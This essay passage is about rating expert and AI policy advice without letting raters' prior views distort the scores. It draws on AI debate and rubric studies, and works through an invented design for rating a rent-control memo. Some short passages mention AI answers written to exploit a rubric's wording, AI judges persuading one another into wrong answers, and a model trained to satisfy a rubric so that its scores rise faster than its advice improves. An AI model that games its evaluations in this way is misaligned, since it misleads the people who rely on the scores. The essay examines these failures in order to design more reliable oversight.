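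A third possibility is to find the weights at which the answer changes. *Including frameworks of public health ethics in computational modelling* does this for infectious disease policies, exploring how sensitive the best policy is to different weights rather than recommending particular ones. For the two invented bullets, A wins whenever stopping effectiveness gets more than about 43% of the weight, if the two harm criteria split the rest. A council member who doesn't know whether the right weight is 55% or 70% therefore doesn't need to settle the question, because A wins either way.

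The rent memo works the same way. If the council requires a total of at least 6 before it relies on a memo, this memo passes for anyone who gives supply at least half the weight.

### Finding the weights people really use

This approach assumes that people know how much weight they give each factor, but they may not. In much of his earlier research, Hammond inferred these weights from people's decisions, a method known as policy capturing. Dhami and Mumpower describe a study in which 81 British judges made bail decisions on 41 invented cases. The cases varied in nine respects, such as the seriousness of the offence and the strength of the defendant's ties to the community. With enough decisions from one person, a researcher can estimate how much each factor affected those decisions, usually by regression, and compare the estimates with the person's own account.

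People can use the method to see what drove bail decisions without knowing which decisions were right, which makes it unusually well suited to questions about rent control.

Across many such studies, people typically relied on about three factors, even when they had more information. In one early study, clinicians couldn't accurately state the weights they had used. Participants in later studies did better when they only had to recognize their own weights among several sets. People also tend to be only moderately consistent when they judge the same case twice.

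So an economist might sincerely claim to care equally about supply and tenants while rating memos almost entirely on supply. The council could check by having each economist give overall ratings to a couple of dozen short invented memos with known strengths and weaknesses, then using regression to estimate the weight the economist gives each factor. These estimates would not show the economist's reasoning directly. Regression often fits people's decisions well, but so do simpler rules, including some that rely on a single factor, and Hammond came to think he had overemphasised regression. Even so, a large gap between stated and estimated weights would be worth raising with the economist before the real memo arrives.

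Settling the weights before anyone sees the scores would also help, just as it helps to commit to hiring criteria before meeting the applicants.

### Objections to the split

Philosophers have argued since at least the 1950s that facts and values can't be separated this neatly. Evidence never completely proves a scientific claim, so someone has to decide how much is enough, and that should depend on how bad a mistake would be. Douglas (2023), in *The importance of values for science*, includes this decision among those for which scientists need social and ethical judgement. In Denver, an expert had to decide from only a few test results whether to rate a bullet as safe for bystanders. Wrongly calling it safe might get a bystander killed, while wrongly calling it dangerous might leave an officer with a worse bullet. A cautious expert and a bold one could therefore give the bullet different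 scores based on the same test results, partly because their values differed.

The best reply is for experts to report their uncertainty. If an expert says there is a 10 to 30% chance that a bullet will pass through a person's body, the council can decide how cautious to be. Hammond, Harvey and Hastie (1992), in *Making Better Use of Scientific Knowledge*, argue that explicit methods for handling uncertainty keep fact and value separate, and that doing without them wastes knowledge and causes needless disputes. Reporting uncertainty solves much of the problem, but somebody still has to decide what counts as a "serious" injury, which ballistics can't settle. An imperfect separation can still be useful. The Denver hearings had mixed questions of fact and value almost completely, so even a rough separation was a big improvement.

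A more practical worry is that experts have priors too, like the manuscript reviewers MacCoun describes. A ballistics expert who has spent years training police officers may well have a view on hollow points, and will know which scores would support it. That view could influence the expert's scores even if someone else sets the weights.

However, a biased score is easier to catch than a biased recommendation. If an expert claims that a bullet rarely passes through a body, someone can fire it into a test material and measure how far it goes. The organisers could also give experts the measurements without the name or type of the bullet, or use experts from both camps and publish the difference between their scores. These checks work less well for the rent memo. Anyone can confirm that it gives a range for its estimates, but raters' scores for the plausibility of its forecast of lost housing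 will depend on what they already think about rent control.

The choice of dimensions is the hardest part to defend as neutral. An FBI article, Scheers and Band (1989), in *Ammunition Selection*, gives an example that compares ammunition on penetration, expansion and weight. These are sensible measures, but a critic could not use them to assign importance to injuries directly and would have to argue about expansion instead. Denver's list was better for the critics because it included two kinds of harm. It still left out things that minority groups might have cared about, such as which neighbourhoods would bear most of the risk.

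If each side has its own weights and its own total, either side can add a dimension and the other can give it a weight of zero. A side that pads the list with near-duplicates of its favourite criterion then affects only its own total. With one shared set of weights, every addition takes weight from something else, so the sides have a reason to pad the list this way and to fight over it.

A weighted sum also assumes that a high enough score on one criterion can make up for any score on another, so enough stopping effectiveness could offset any amount of injury. Nagler seems to have rejected that trade-off, since he said nothing could justify the extensive injuries from hollow points. People who hold such a view need a minimum score on that criterion, with any option below it rejected whatever its total. An economist who thinks no housing policy should force out elderly tenants could ask for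 a similar minimum in the rubric. If the other economist refuses, the council can look at the result with and without the minimum.

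## Rating AI answers with opposed judges and with agreed rubrics

In Denver, ballistics experts scored the bullets, and anyone who doubted a score could fire a bullet and measure what it did. An AI system's policy memo is harder to check, especially if the system draws on more knowledge of housing than the council members reading it have. AI researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for the problem of supervising systems that have more knowledge than their supervisors. Researchers have tested several parts of an adversarial collaboration on AI answers, though apparently never all of them together.

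### Judges chosen for their beliefs

The experiment closest to the case of the two economists is Rahman and colleagues' *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025). They recruited Americans with either mainstream or sceptical beliefs and asked them to judge factual claims about COVID-19 and climate change. For COVID-19, the beliefs concerned where the virus came from and how well vaccines and masks work.

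In one condition, a human judge heard two AI advisers argue opposite sides of a claim. In the other, called consultancy, the judge heard a single adviser, which might be arguing for the false answer. GPT-4o played all the advisers and had no information about the judge's beliefs. Each judge assessed several claims, and the researchers measured how often judges were right and how well their confidence matched their accuracy.

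Debate did better on both measures. Judges were 4 to 10 percentage points more accurate with two advisers than with one. On the COVID-19 claims, the advantage was as much as 15.2 points for judges with mainstream beliefs, but 4.7 points for sceptics.

With a single adviser, the mainstream judges did worse than the sceptics. Their odds of judging a COVID-19 claim correctly were 0.70 times the sceptics' odds, so their larger gain from debate doesn't show that debate mainly helps people who are already mostly right. Suppose sceptics with one adviser were right 65% of the time, which is odds of 0.65/0.35, or 1.86. Multiplying by 0.70 gives odds of 1.30, so mainstream judges would be right 57% of the time. Adding each group's gain from debate brings the sceptics to 70% and the mainstream judges to 72%.

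The 65% is invented, but the direct comparison in debates gives a similar result, with an odds ratio of 1.10. So the gains were unequal mostly because a gap that appeared with one adviser closed with two. Rahman and colleagues suggest that debate helped mainstream judges by exposing them to competing evidence and counterarguments. The transcripts fit this explanation, since advisers cited conflicting evidence on 67% of claims in debates and on 43 to 56% in consultancy. People with mainstream beliefs may also be more willing to trust a single adviser that sounds like an expert, but the experiment didn't test that.

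These results are all uncertain. The gap under consultancy could be chance (p = 0.11), and so could the difference between the gaps in the two conditions (p = 0.13). The margin of error on the 1.10 runs from 0.71 to 1.71, so if sceptics were right 70% of the time after a debate, mainstream judges could have been right between 62% and 80% of the time.

For the economists, the 1.10 matters more than the gain in accuracy, because it measures how much people's judgements still depended on their prior beliefs. It suggests that hearing both sides might make two opposed raters about equally reliable, at least on questions of fact.

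Rahman and colleagues also tried giving AI judges human-like personas. After a debate, these judges were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for people and 69.8% for AI judges without personas.

### A follow-up on unfamiliar subjects

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recorded people's answers before and after the advice. The 507 participants judged claims about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). About half began with a false general belief, for example that supersonic aircraft had never existed.

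Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy barely changed it (51.3% before, 48.8% after). But the debate group started ten points lower, so it had more room to improve. The 507 participants were split across five conditions, with about 100 in each, so the 9-point gap in final accuracy is within the margin of error. Participants chose between two statements, so even 57.6% isn't far above the 50% expected from guessing.

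The participants' mistakes probably came from knowing little about the subject. An economist who has argued about rent control for twenty years has firmer beliefs than someone who has never thought about supersonic aircraft, and may be harder to persuade. In Carro and colleagues' data, people who were less confident at the start gained about 4 points more than confident people, but that difference could also be due to chance.

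Combining judgements seemed to help. When the researchers pooled several people's answers by majority vote, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. With votes weighted by confidence, it rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussing the debate with each other did not improve people's accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it. These discussions lasted only three to ten minutes, whereas the AI risk forecasters argued for eight weeks. Still, a council should probably collect its economists' scores before they talk to each other, to see whether talking improves them.

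The results for AI judges were much less encouraging than the results with personas. Carro and colleagues put a true or a false general belief in each AI judge's instructions. With Claude Sonnet 4, debate pushed both kinds of judge further in the direction they already leaned. Accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% for judges with the true belief and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% for judges with the false one. This somewhat resembles the death penalty experiment, in which students on both sides became more extreme after reading the same two studies. Some other models improved overall, most clearly Gemini 2.5 Pro, which went from 50.3% to 60.1%.

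When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus after a debate, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. In panels where two of the three judges held the correct belief, accuracy fell from 92.6% to 81.9%, so one mistaken judge sometimes talked the other two out of the right answer. Panels of seven judges drawn from several models improved from 58.3% to 64.3% after a discussion that didn't require consensus. All of these models are now well behind the best ones, and the researchers chose them to stand in for a supervisor whose task is beyond its ability.

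### Advisers that look for their crux

In a debate, neither adviser may concede, even after the other has found its mistake. Jiang and colleagues drop this restriction in a procedure they call disagreement resolution.

1. Two AI models answer the same question separately, and each writes an argument for its answer. The procedure goes ahead only if the answers differ.

2. Each model reads the other's argument and looks for the crux, which here means the disputed premise, step or smaller question behind the different answers.

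3. Each updates its confidence, then either keeps its answer or adopts the other's.

4. Each writes a new argument. The cycle repeats until the models agree or have taken five turns.

5. A weaker model, the judge, reads the whole exchange and gives the final answer.

Jiang and colleagues tested this on 620 very hard multiple-choice questions. The questions came from GPQA (graduate-level biology, physics and chemistry), SuperGPQA (285 academic disciplines) and Humanity's Last Exam (also expert questions). In the main comparison, exactly one of the two advisers started with the right answer. The judges were two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B. The table gives the percentage of correct final answers for each pair of advisers.

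| What the judge saw | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the question | 19.2 | 19.9 | 19.6 |
| A debate | 52.2 | 46.3 | 49.2 |
| Two separate arguments, with no exchange | 59.3 | 54.6 | 57.0 |
| Disagreement resolution | 56.5 | 67.6 | 62.1 |
| *No judge: the stronger adviser's first answer* | 64.4 | 64.9 | 64.6 |

Disagreement resolution beat debate by 12.9 points on average and in 10 of the 12 combinations of advisers, judge and question set. The judge even did better after reading two arguments written independently than after reading a debate.

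The last row shows that a judge that ignored the discussion and always sided with the stronger adviser would have done slightly better on average than every method. In practice, nobody may know which adviser is stronger. Jiang and colleagues therefore repeated the test with questions chosen so that each adviser started out right about half the time. Always siding with one adviser would then give 50% accuracy, while disagreement resolution averaged about 59%. The exchange therefore helped the judge on average, but not in every test. With GPT-4o and Claude on Humanity's Last Exam, accuracy was about 35%, worse than tossing a coin between the two answers.

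The judge had little effect on these results. The advisers reached agreement at least 96% of the time, and GPT-4o-mini, as the judge, accepted their agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases. The 62.1% therefore mostly measures how often two AI models persuade each other of the right answer. In roughly a third of cases they agreed on the wrong one, which Jiang and colleagues call an agreement trap. A council that watched two AI systems start out opposed and end up agreeing would probably be reassured, even when the agreed answer was wrong.

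The advisers' stated confidence wouldn't have helped anyone spot their wrong answers. Jiang and colleagues scored it by squared error, counting "high" confidence as 75%, so a "high" rating scores 0.06 if the answer is right and 0.56 if it is wrong. The models averaged between 0.07 and 0.14 when they settled on the right answer, and between 0.41 and 0.55 when they settled on the wrong one. A model that gave "high" every time would produce nearly the same numbers, though Jiang and colleagues read them as a sign that the models are better calibrated when they move towards the truth.

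GPT-4o adopted the other model's answer in 86% of its moves, and about two in five of those switches replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Kahneman worried about the opposite problem, that people never change their minds. A procedure designed for stubborn people may need different safeguards when the participants switch answers so easily.

The advantage over debate also depended on the judge. With GPT-4o and Claude as advisers, disagreement resolution scored 6.3 points higher than debate with the weakest judges but about 3 points lower with stronger ones. Jiang and colleagues think a capable judge can learn from watching two sides argue against each other, while a weak one gets confused. If so, two experienced economists might get more from reading the best case for and against a rent cap than from a text that two models had already agreed on.

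### When neither side is right

In both the COVID-19 debates and the main comparison by Jiang and colleagues, one side was always right. Elasky and Nakasako, in a post on the forum LessWrong, report an experiment without that guarantee, in which AI models proposed solutions to programming tasks and argued for them before a judge. When both proposals were wrong, the judge reached the correct verdict 11% of the time after a debate, compared with 62% when the two models made their cases without answering each other.

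Their explanation is that a judge who sees two confident debaters answer each other's objections assumes one of them must have a point. Without that exchange, the judge stays more suspicious.

This could easily happen with rent control. One AI system might argue that a cap would cut the supply of rented homes by 10%, and another that it would have no effect. The true figure might be 3%, or landlords might keep their flats but let them to tourists. A council that asked only which system had argued better would then adopt a bad forecast. The rating form should at least let the economists reject both forecasts.

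### Criteria written by physicians

A rubric avoids some of these problems because the rater doesn't have to pick a winner between two speakers. The best-known example for AI answers is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. It contains 5,000 health conversations, some with members of the public and some with health professionals. A group of 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for judging the AI's next reply. Each criterion applies to a particular conversation and is worth between −10 and 10 points.

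Suppose a user describes crushing chest pain. The physicians might give 10 points for telling the user to call an ambulance, 4 for using plain language, and −8 for suggesting that the user wait until morning. An AI model, GPT-4.1, then checks which criteria each reply meets. A reply that recommends an ambulance but is full of jargon earns 10 of the 14 available points, or 71%.

OpenAI also chose 34 consensus criteria for especially important behaviour, such as sending people to emergency care when they need it. It applied each criterion only to conversations where physicians agreed it was relevant. Physicians in HealthBench still often disagreed about whether a reply met a criterion, so OpenAI compared its AI grader with how well physicians matched one another rather than with a perfect score. The grader did about as well as a typical physician.

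How much raters disagree depends partly on what a criterion requires them to judge. *Autorubric* (2026) sorted 2,793 judgements by the wording of the criterion. The rate of disagreement was 27.9% for criteria that called for critical analysis, such as an assessment of strengths and limitations, and about 21% for those that only required checking whether an answer explained or mentioned something. The difference isn't large, and *Autorubric* warns that it doesn't show that rewriting a criterion would make raters more consistent. It does fit what one would expect of the rent memo, where two economists should find it easier to agree on whether the memo mentions displaced tenants than on whether it weighs the evidence about them fairly.

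HealthBench deals with the first two of the four ways a prior view can enter a rating, because the physicians fix the criteria and the points before anyone grades the reply. In that respect it resembles the grading experiment with the two boys' stories. But OpenAI recruited the physicians for their medical expertise, and they didn't represent opposing camps. They could usually assume that the patient should survive and that a reply shouldn't frighten people needlessly. The economists share fewer assumptions, and if they kept only the criteria both considered relevant, they might lose the ones they care about most.

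Experts who agree can also be wrong. For decades, many doctors advised parents to put babies to sleep on their fronts, which increases the risk of cot death. An AI that gave better advice would have scored lower on a rubric written by a panel of those doctors.

### What happens when criteria conflict

The points in HealthBench determine how much each criterion counts against the others. Many rubrics list what an answer should do without setting these trade-offs. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) examines how AI judges use such a list when one answer is better on some criteria and worse on others.

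It uses as a benchmark a strict rule under which an answer wins only if it does at least as well as the other on every criterion and better on at least one. Two answers that pass and fail the same criteria are tied. In every other case the rubric doesn't determine a winner, and the judge should say so. Under this rule, Denver's new bullet beats the old one, but neither of the two invented bullets beats the other.

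Most of the AI judges gave one anyway. The models that don't reason at length before answering made up a majority rule, under which the answer that passes more criteria wins. When the rubric didn't supply the premise needed to justify trade-offs, a leading reasoning model left it out too. A majority rule gives every criterion the same weight, which wasn't neutral for the bullets either.

A judge can match human raters closely while settling conflicts by a rule that nobody chose, so someone who read only the agreement rate would think the rubric was working. *PReMISE* (2026) argues more generally that "agreement is not validity", since several judges can misread a rubric in the same way. It also warns that a rubric which predicts people's preferences well on ordinary answers can still give high marks to answers written to exploit its wording. This problem is growing because developers increasingly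 use rubrics in training, where a model has many chances to find such loopholes.

The two economists should use the rubric either to set a rule for settling conflicts between criteria or to instruct raters to report the conflict and leave the choice to the council. If the council uses an AI grader, it needs the same instruction. Otherwise, the grader may choose the weights that the economists couldn't agree on.

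### Rubrics for political answers

The best precedent for the rent memo would be a rubric for judging AI answers that people with opposing politics wrote together, but none seems to have appeared by late 2026. In the study of balanced approval described at the start, liberals and conservatives rated the answers, but the researchers chose the questions. Recent rubrics for political answers are designed to be fair in other ways.

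One way to test an AI's political neutrality is to compare how it treats two opposite requests. *Clash of Languages* (2026) uses a rubric from Anthropic, the maker of Claude, to test whether models stay neutral across languages. An AI judge reads a request to argue for a position, a request to argue against it, and both replies, then decides whether the model treated the requests equally. It also rates how far each reply complied and how much it hedged. If replies arguing against a policy contain more caveats than those arguing for it, the model is leaning towards the policy.

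The council could do this without knowing anything about rents. It could ask the AI for one memo in favour of the cap and one against, and have the economists check whether both were written with the same care and included the same number of reservations. A large difference would be a good reason to distrust the original memo. Equal treatment would be weaker evidence for trusting it, because both new memos might be equally poor. And if the research does point one way, an AI that presents the two sides as equally strong is misleading the council.

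*Polistemics* (2026) instead asks only about matters on record. The AI answers questions about where a political party stands on a statement, using passages that the researchers supply. Three rubrics cover whether the answer is faithful to the passages, impartial, and appropriately certain. Some passages are irrelevant, and in one condition two of them attribute opposite positions to the same party. The AI judge is told which kind of evidence the answerer received, so it can assess whether a confident answer was justified.

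This works because supporters and opponents of a party can check its position against the same text. Part of the rent memo can be checked the same way. If it cites a study of another city's rent cap, both economists can read the study and see whether the memo reports it correctly, whatever they think of rent control.

These experiments relied on either known right answers or general professional agreement about what is good, and the rest of the memo has neither. Rahman and colleagues, Carro and colleagues, and Jiang and colleagues knew the right answers, so they could count how often each method found them. HealthBench has no single right answer for a conversation, but its grading can rely on what physicians generally regard as good care. Economists share some standards of method, for instance that a study of a rent cap should compare the city with similar cities that had none. But those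 standards can't settle how many evictions a policy must prevent to justify one fewer new flat, or what rents in this city would have been under the other policy.

The council could still have the economists read an AI debate about the memo, or have two AI systems look for the crux, and then see whether the ratings of 8 and 4 moved closer together. But if both economists moved to 6, the council couldn't tell without an answer key whether the new ratings were better. The AI panels that had to reach a consensus also agreed more, but they were right less often than before.

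## A worked design for rating AI policy advice

*Theoretical adversarial collaboration* (McQueen and Müller, 2026) gives a five-step template for disputes that no experiment can settle. It draws on several years of work between Kelvin McQueen, a philosopher, and Markus Müller, a physicist, who disagree about whether reality is fundamentally an external physical world. Müller thinks that first-person states are fundamental and that shared worlds emerge from them. No experiment can settle this, just as none can show what rents would have been under a different policy. In the template, an advocate defends a claim, which may be a policy proposal, and a critic challenges it.

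1. They identify their core disagreement and agree on what evidence, argument or reasoning would be enough to shift their views.

2. The critic restates the claim in its strongest form and practises defending it. The advocate supervises, so that the critic doesn't end up attacking a position nobody holds.

3. The critic develops objections to that version, and the advocate checks that they don't rest on a misunderstanding.

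4. The advocate answers the objections using ideas already published in the claim's defence. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until one of them has something to concede.

5. Either the critic concedes that a new and non-obvious argument meets an objection, or the advocate concedes that the claim needs revising or adding to.

A neutral mediator is optional. The 2001 protocol that came out of the Linda dispute has no step equivalent to the supervised restatement and relies on new experiments to change people's minds.

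The last step lets a collaboration succeed even if nobody changes their overall view. In *Realism about the external world* (McQueen and Müller, 2026), McQueen objected that it was unclear what the probabilities in Müller's theory were probabilities of, and Müller agreed that this needed more work. McQueen also pointed out that people can't know everything about their own state. Müller accepted that he had said too little about this but argued that it didn't undermine his main result, and both kept their overall views.

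This standard is modest, and the participants themselves decide whether they have met it, which is a conflict of interest because they also want to publish. It is still more realistic than expecting two economists to agree about rent control.

### Two economists and an arbiter

A council could build a rating procedure on this template. The case below is invented, including every score in it.

A supporter of rent control thinks there is a 20% chance that a cap would cut the city's supply of rented homes by more than 5% within five years. An opponent puts the chance at 80%. The arbiter is a retired auditor whom both trust.

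Following the template, the economists first say which arguments would change their views. Both name the effect of exempting new buildings from the caps. She would go up to 40% if caps with this exemption had still slowed construction elsewhere, and he would come down to 60% if they hadn't. As with the cruxes in the AI risk project, each also records how likely they think such a finding is. The arbiter notes that any memo worth relying on should discuss the exemption.

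Each economist then writes half a page making the other's case. She writes that opponents of caps worry about landlords' income, and he corrects the draft to say they worry about future tenants who won't find a flat. If he rejects three drafts in a row, either she hasn't understood his case or he won't accept anyone's statement of it, and the arbiter has to work out which.

The two evaluators' condition for success is that they give similar scores to equally good memos, whatever the memos recommend, and both mark down a bad one. They can meet this condition and still disagree about rent control.

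### Ratings without a rubric

The AI's memo to the council recommends rejecting the cap. The arbiter asks the same AI for a second memo, with the same length and instructions, that recommends adopting it. An outside economist confirms that the two memos are about equally good. The two evaluating economists then give each memo an overall rating out of 10 before anyone drafts a rubric.

| | Memo for the cap | Memo against the cap | Gain for the memo the rater agrees with |
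|---|---|---|---|
| Supporter | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Opponent | 3 | 7 | 4 |

The average gain, 4 points, is the prior-agreement effect:

Average gain = ½ × [(supporter's score for − supporter's score against) + (opponent's score against − opponent's score for)]

The twin memos don't have to match perfectly. If the memo for the cap is a point better and both economists notice, the supporter's gain would be 5 and the opponent's 3, but the average would still be 4. Averaging across raters from both sides cancels out a difference in quality, provided they both see it.

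Averaging the ratings without using the rubric works only if the panel is balanced. Each memo also averages 5.5 on this panel, but with three such supporters and one such opponent, the memo for the cap would average 6.75 and the equally good memo against the cap 4.75.

### Criteria with scoring anchors

If the economists each wrote their own rubric, their scores would probably still differ widely. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), experts independently wrote rubrics of about 11 criteria each for the same questions. Fewer than half of the pairs of scores fell within ten percentage points of each other, and in one case the scores ranged from 0% to 100%.

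So they draft one together. For each criterion they write anchors, which are short descriptions of what earns a particular score.

| Criterion | Score of 2 | Score of 5 | Score of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of cited facts | Misreports a fact that the recommendation depends on | Gets the main facts right and some minor ones wrong | Matches its sources on every fact checked |
| Treatment of contrary evidence | Mentions none | Names the strongest contrary study | Also explains why the recommendation survives it |
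| Stated uncertainty | Gives single figures only | Gives a range for the main estimates | Also explains where the range comes from |
| Forecasts that can be checked | Gives none with a figure and a date | Gives one, for lost homes or for displaced tenants | Gives one for each |

Before they see any memo scored this way, the economists write down their weights separately, as the two sides in the Denver bullet dispute could have done. She gives accuracy and forecasts 30% each and the other two 20% each. He gives contrary evidence 40% and the rest 20% each.

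Vague wording is the most likely failure in this design, and New Zealand's government has already encountered it. Its agencies must report every year on the quality of their policy advice. The Policy Project's *A guide for panels assessing policy advice papers* (2025) gives them 17 elements to look for and a scale from 1 (unacceptable) to 5 (outstanding). A paper rated 4 "meets all the relevant quality standards", while a paper rated 3 meets them overall "but with some shortfalls".

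Even with those anchors, a one-point difference between papers nearly vanished when a new panel rescored them. *Policy Quality Framework Independent Panel Review of Papers* (Scott, 2023) reports the panel's blind scores for 52 papers from 26 agencies. Papers that had first received a 3 averaged 3.06, and those that had received a 4 averaged 3.22. Some of this is to be expected, because papers picked for a high score were partly lucky the first time, and the new panel didn't know the background to the papers. Scott also suggests that some assessors might start from the full standard and deduct marks for failings, while others might reward signs of excellent work and forgive the rest.

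The economists would notice this problem when their scores differ and each can quote the same anchor in support. Adding numbers to a criterion won't necessarily help. *Autorubric* reports the highest disagreement, 37%, for criteria with a quantitative requirement, although that figure is based on only 30 judgements.

The council might also ask an AI to write the rubric, though *RubricBench* (2026) gives a reason for caution. Two experienced raters compared pairs of answers and were right 92% of the time with rubrics written by people, but only 61% of the time with rubrics generated by a Gemini model. Guessing would have given 50%. Newer models may write better rubrics, but the result shows that careful raters can't make up for a bad rubric.

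### Practice memos, then a freeze

People often don't know their own criteria until they have graded something. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) calls this criteria drift. Its participants graded the output of language models and kept changing their criteria as they went. Two of them first wanted every item in a list to be a proper noun, but after seeing some answers they decided it was enough if most were.

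For this reason the economists score practice memos before they finalize the rubric. Scoring a memo on parking charges, which neither feels strongly about, will expose unclear wording in the rubric. They also score a memo on another country's rent cap, which will show where their priors affect their scores.

A practice round can raise agreement. For *Will It Teach as Intended?* (2026), people and an AI rated 58 records of teaching chatbots at work on four criteria. The researchers then rewrote the instructions for the criteria with low agreement, and the share of identical ratings rose from 76.7% to 82.8%.

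But raters can agree more without being right more often. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) had an AI clarify the rubric clauses on which five AI judges disagreed most. On news summaries, the judges' agreement with one another rose by 0.069, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, but their agreement with human experts didn't detectably change. On medical conversations and general chat, neither kind of agreement improved by the threshold the researchers had set in advance. If the economists' practice scores converge, the arbiter learns little more than that they read the anchors the same way.

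The arbiter freezes the rubric after practice. Otherwise the supporter might give the memo against the cap a 7, dislike the result, and propose adding a criterion on the health of evicted tenants. The warning signs are that the proposal comes after an unwelcome score and that everyone can tell which memo it would help.

She may still be right about the criterion. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) argues for updating criteria during an AI's training, because weaknesses that nobody listed at the start keep appearing. The arbiter can accept the change for future memos and keep the scores already given under the old version. If the council strongly wants to apply the change to the current memo, the arbiter should report the totals under both versions.

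### Scoring alone, and the remaining gap

Before scoring, each economist writes down the score they expect to give, a score that would surprise them, and what that surprise would mean. The supporter writes that she expects to give the memo against the cap a 5, would be surprised by a 7, and would take a 7 to mean that the council could reasonably rely on it. The economists also predict each other's scores. *Publication Prejudices* (Mahoney, 1977) suggests that reviewers are poor at this. On a measure where 1 is perfect agreement, its reviewers expected to agree at 0.69 about a study's methods, but they actually agreed at 0.03.

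To avoid a stalemate like the one in the rigidity study, they also agree that an average gain of 1.5 points or less will count as small.

They then score the twins without talking to each other. Each total uses the rater's own weights.

| Criterion | Supporter: memo for the cap | Supporter: memo against | Opponent: memo for the cap | Opponent: memo against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of cited facts | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
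| Treatment of contrary evidence | 7 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Stated uncertainty | 7 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Forecasts that can be checked | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| **Total** | **7** | **6** | **5** | **6** |

Her total for the memo in favour, for instance, is (0.3 × 8) + (0.2 × 7) + (0.2 × 7) + (0.3 × 6). Each economist now gives the memo they agree with 1 point more than its twin, so the average gain falls from 4 to 1. An unbalanced panel would also do less damage. Three such supporters and one such opponent would give the twins average scores of 6.5 and 6.

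The table also shows where the economists' priors still affect the scores. The two economists agree completely on accuracy and forecasts. Their widest gap is over how the memo for the cap treats contrary evidence, which she scores 7 and he scores 3. With his weights, those 4 points account for 1.6 of the 2 points between their totals, so the arbiter should start there.

Suppose the memo takes one sentence to dismiss a study in which a cap reduced building, saying the study is out of date. She counted that sentence as an explanation and he didn't. The arbiter asks both to point to the passage and the anchor they relied on. Either may change a score, but only with a written reason, and the council also sees the original scores.

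The arbiter shouldn't push for a single score. Members of New Zealand's panels also score alone at first, but then they agree on a collective score, and the chair can decide when opinions conflict. A collective score suits an annual performance report, but here it would hide the one disagreement the council most needs to know about.

The arbiter should also expect few changes to the ratings. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts rated teaching videos and then saw an AI's ratings, some of them deliberately wrong. They revised only 17% of their ratings after seeing a correct AI rating and 21% after seeing a wrong one. If the economists agree on everything after a meeting, they may have traded concessions instead of rereading the memo, and the arbiter should be able to tell from their written reasons.

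The fall from 4 to 1 could also be luck. If a rater's score for the same memo typically varies by about a point from one reading to the next, the average gain from one pair of twins has a margin of error of about 2 points either way. Six pairs would reduce that to about 0.8. The economists have already read these twins, and may remember their first ratings or guess that the arbiter is looking for bias. A better trial would use more pairs, mix them with unrelated memos, and randomly assign each pair to an overall rating or the rubric.

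### Memos with planted errors

The economists could also reduce the gain by vetoing each other's criteria until only trivial ones were left, such as correct spelling. If both then gave every memo a 9, the average gain would be 0, which looks better than the 1 they got with a serious rubric.

The arbiter can detect this by including memos with a planted error, such as a false central figure, that both sides should mark down. Such a memo still gets a 9 on the empty rubric.

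The arbiter should plant errors in memos on both sides. In Mahoney's experiment, 10 of the 14 reviewers with unwelcome results noticed the accidental mistake, compared with 3 of the 12 with welcome ones. These groups are small, but the result also affected error detection in a larger experiment. According to EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010), 210 reviewers for two medical journals read one of two versions of a trial report, which were identical except that one found a benefit and the other found no difference. Reviewers detected more errors in the version that found no difference.

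Suppose the twin memos in a new pair both cite a study that found a 6% fall in rented homes. The arbiter changes the figure to 16% in the memo against the cap and to 0.6% in the memo for it, so each error helps that memo's case. Both economists should give both memos a 2 for accuracy. If the supporter of the cap gives a 2 to the memo with 16% and an 8 to the memo with 0.6%, she is checking only the figures that count against her view.

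With the weights above, lowering a memo's accuracy score from 8 to 2 takes 1.8 points off her total and 1.2 off his. That is a small penalty for an error that could mislead the whole council, so the economists should set a minimum accuracy score that rules out any memo with a 2.

Planting errors well is hard. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, put 100 errors into ten psychology papers and had AI systems review them. The errors in the first version of the test were so basic that the systems caught nearly all of them. In the final version, the best system caught 71 and all the systems together caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, such as a deleted statement that the researchers had reported all their measures.

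A planted omission in the rent memo might be the sentence saying that the cap in the 6% study exempted new buildings. If both economists miss it, the rubric may be empty, or the error may be too subtle. Planting errors of different sizes helps to tell which. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) uses three levels, from subtle to blatant, and adds a clean copy of each paper to count false alarms. Raters who miss only the subtle errors are probably doing their best with a sound rubric. One missed error proves little, since experts in *EduPanel* detected 29% of planted errors when the AI's rating was wrong by two points and 55% when it was wrong by four.

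The clean copies matter because an economist who knows about the planted errors may start to see errors that aren't there. The arbiter also needs someone on each side, other than the two raters, to confirm that each planted error is an error. Litvak admits to not having checked all 100 by hand.

### Leanings that both sides share

Matched memos reveal a bias only when it pulls the two economists in opposite directions. If both are impressed by long reference lists, both will overrate a padded memo, and the average gain will stay at 1. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) found something similar among people assessing chatbot answers. The participants considered answers with several references more credible and were more satisfied with dense ones, but they had no consistent way of judging the quality of the references.

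The arbiter can test for this leaning by adding ten irrelevant references to a memo. If both economists then score the memo higher, they share the leaning. Shared assumptions about housing are harder to find. Both economists might assume that the city can enforce a cap, or ignore what happens to rents in the next town. A housing inspector or letting agent who reads the rubric might spot the gap, and it would be easy to ask one, but some shared assumptions may still be missed.

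### An AI trained to satisfy the rubric

If the AI's supplier learns what the rubric rewards, it can train the model to score well. The scores will then rise faster than the quality of the advice.

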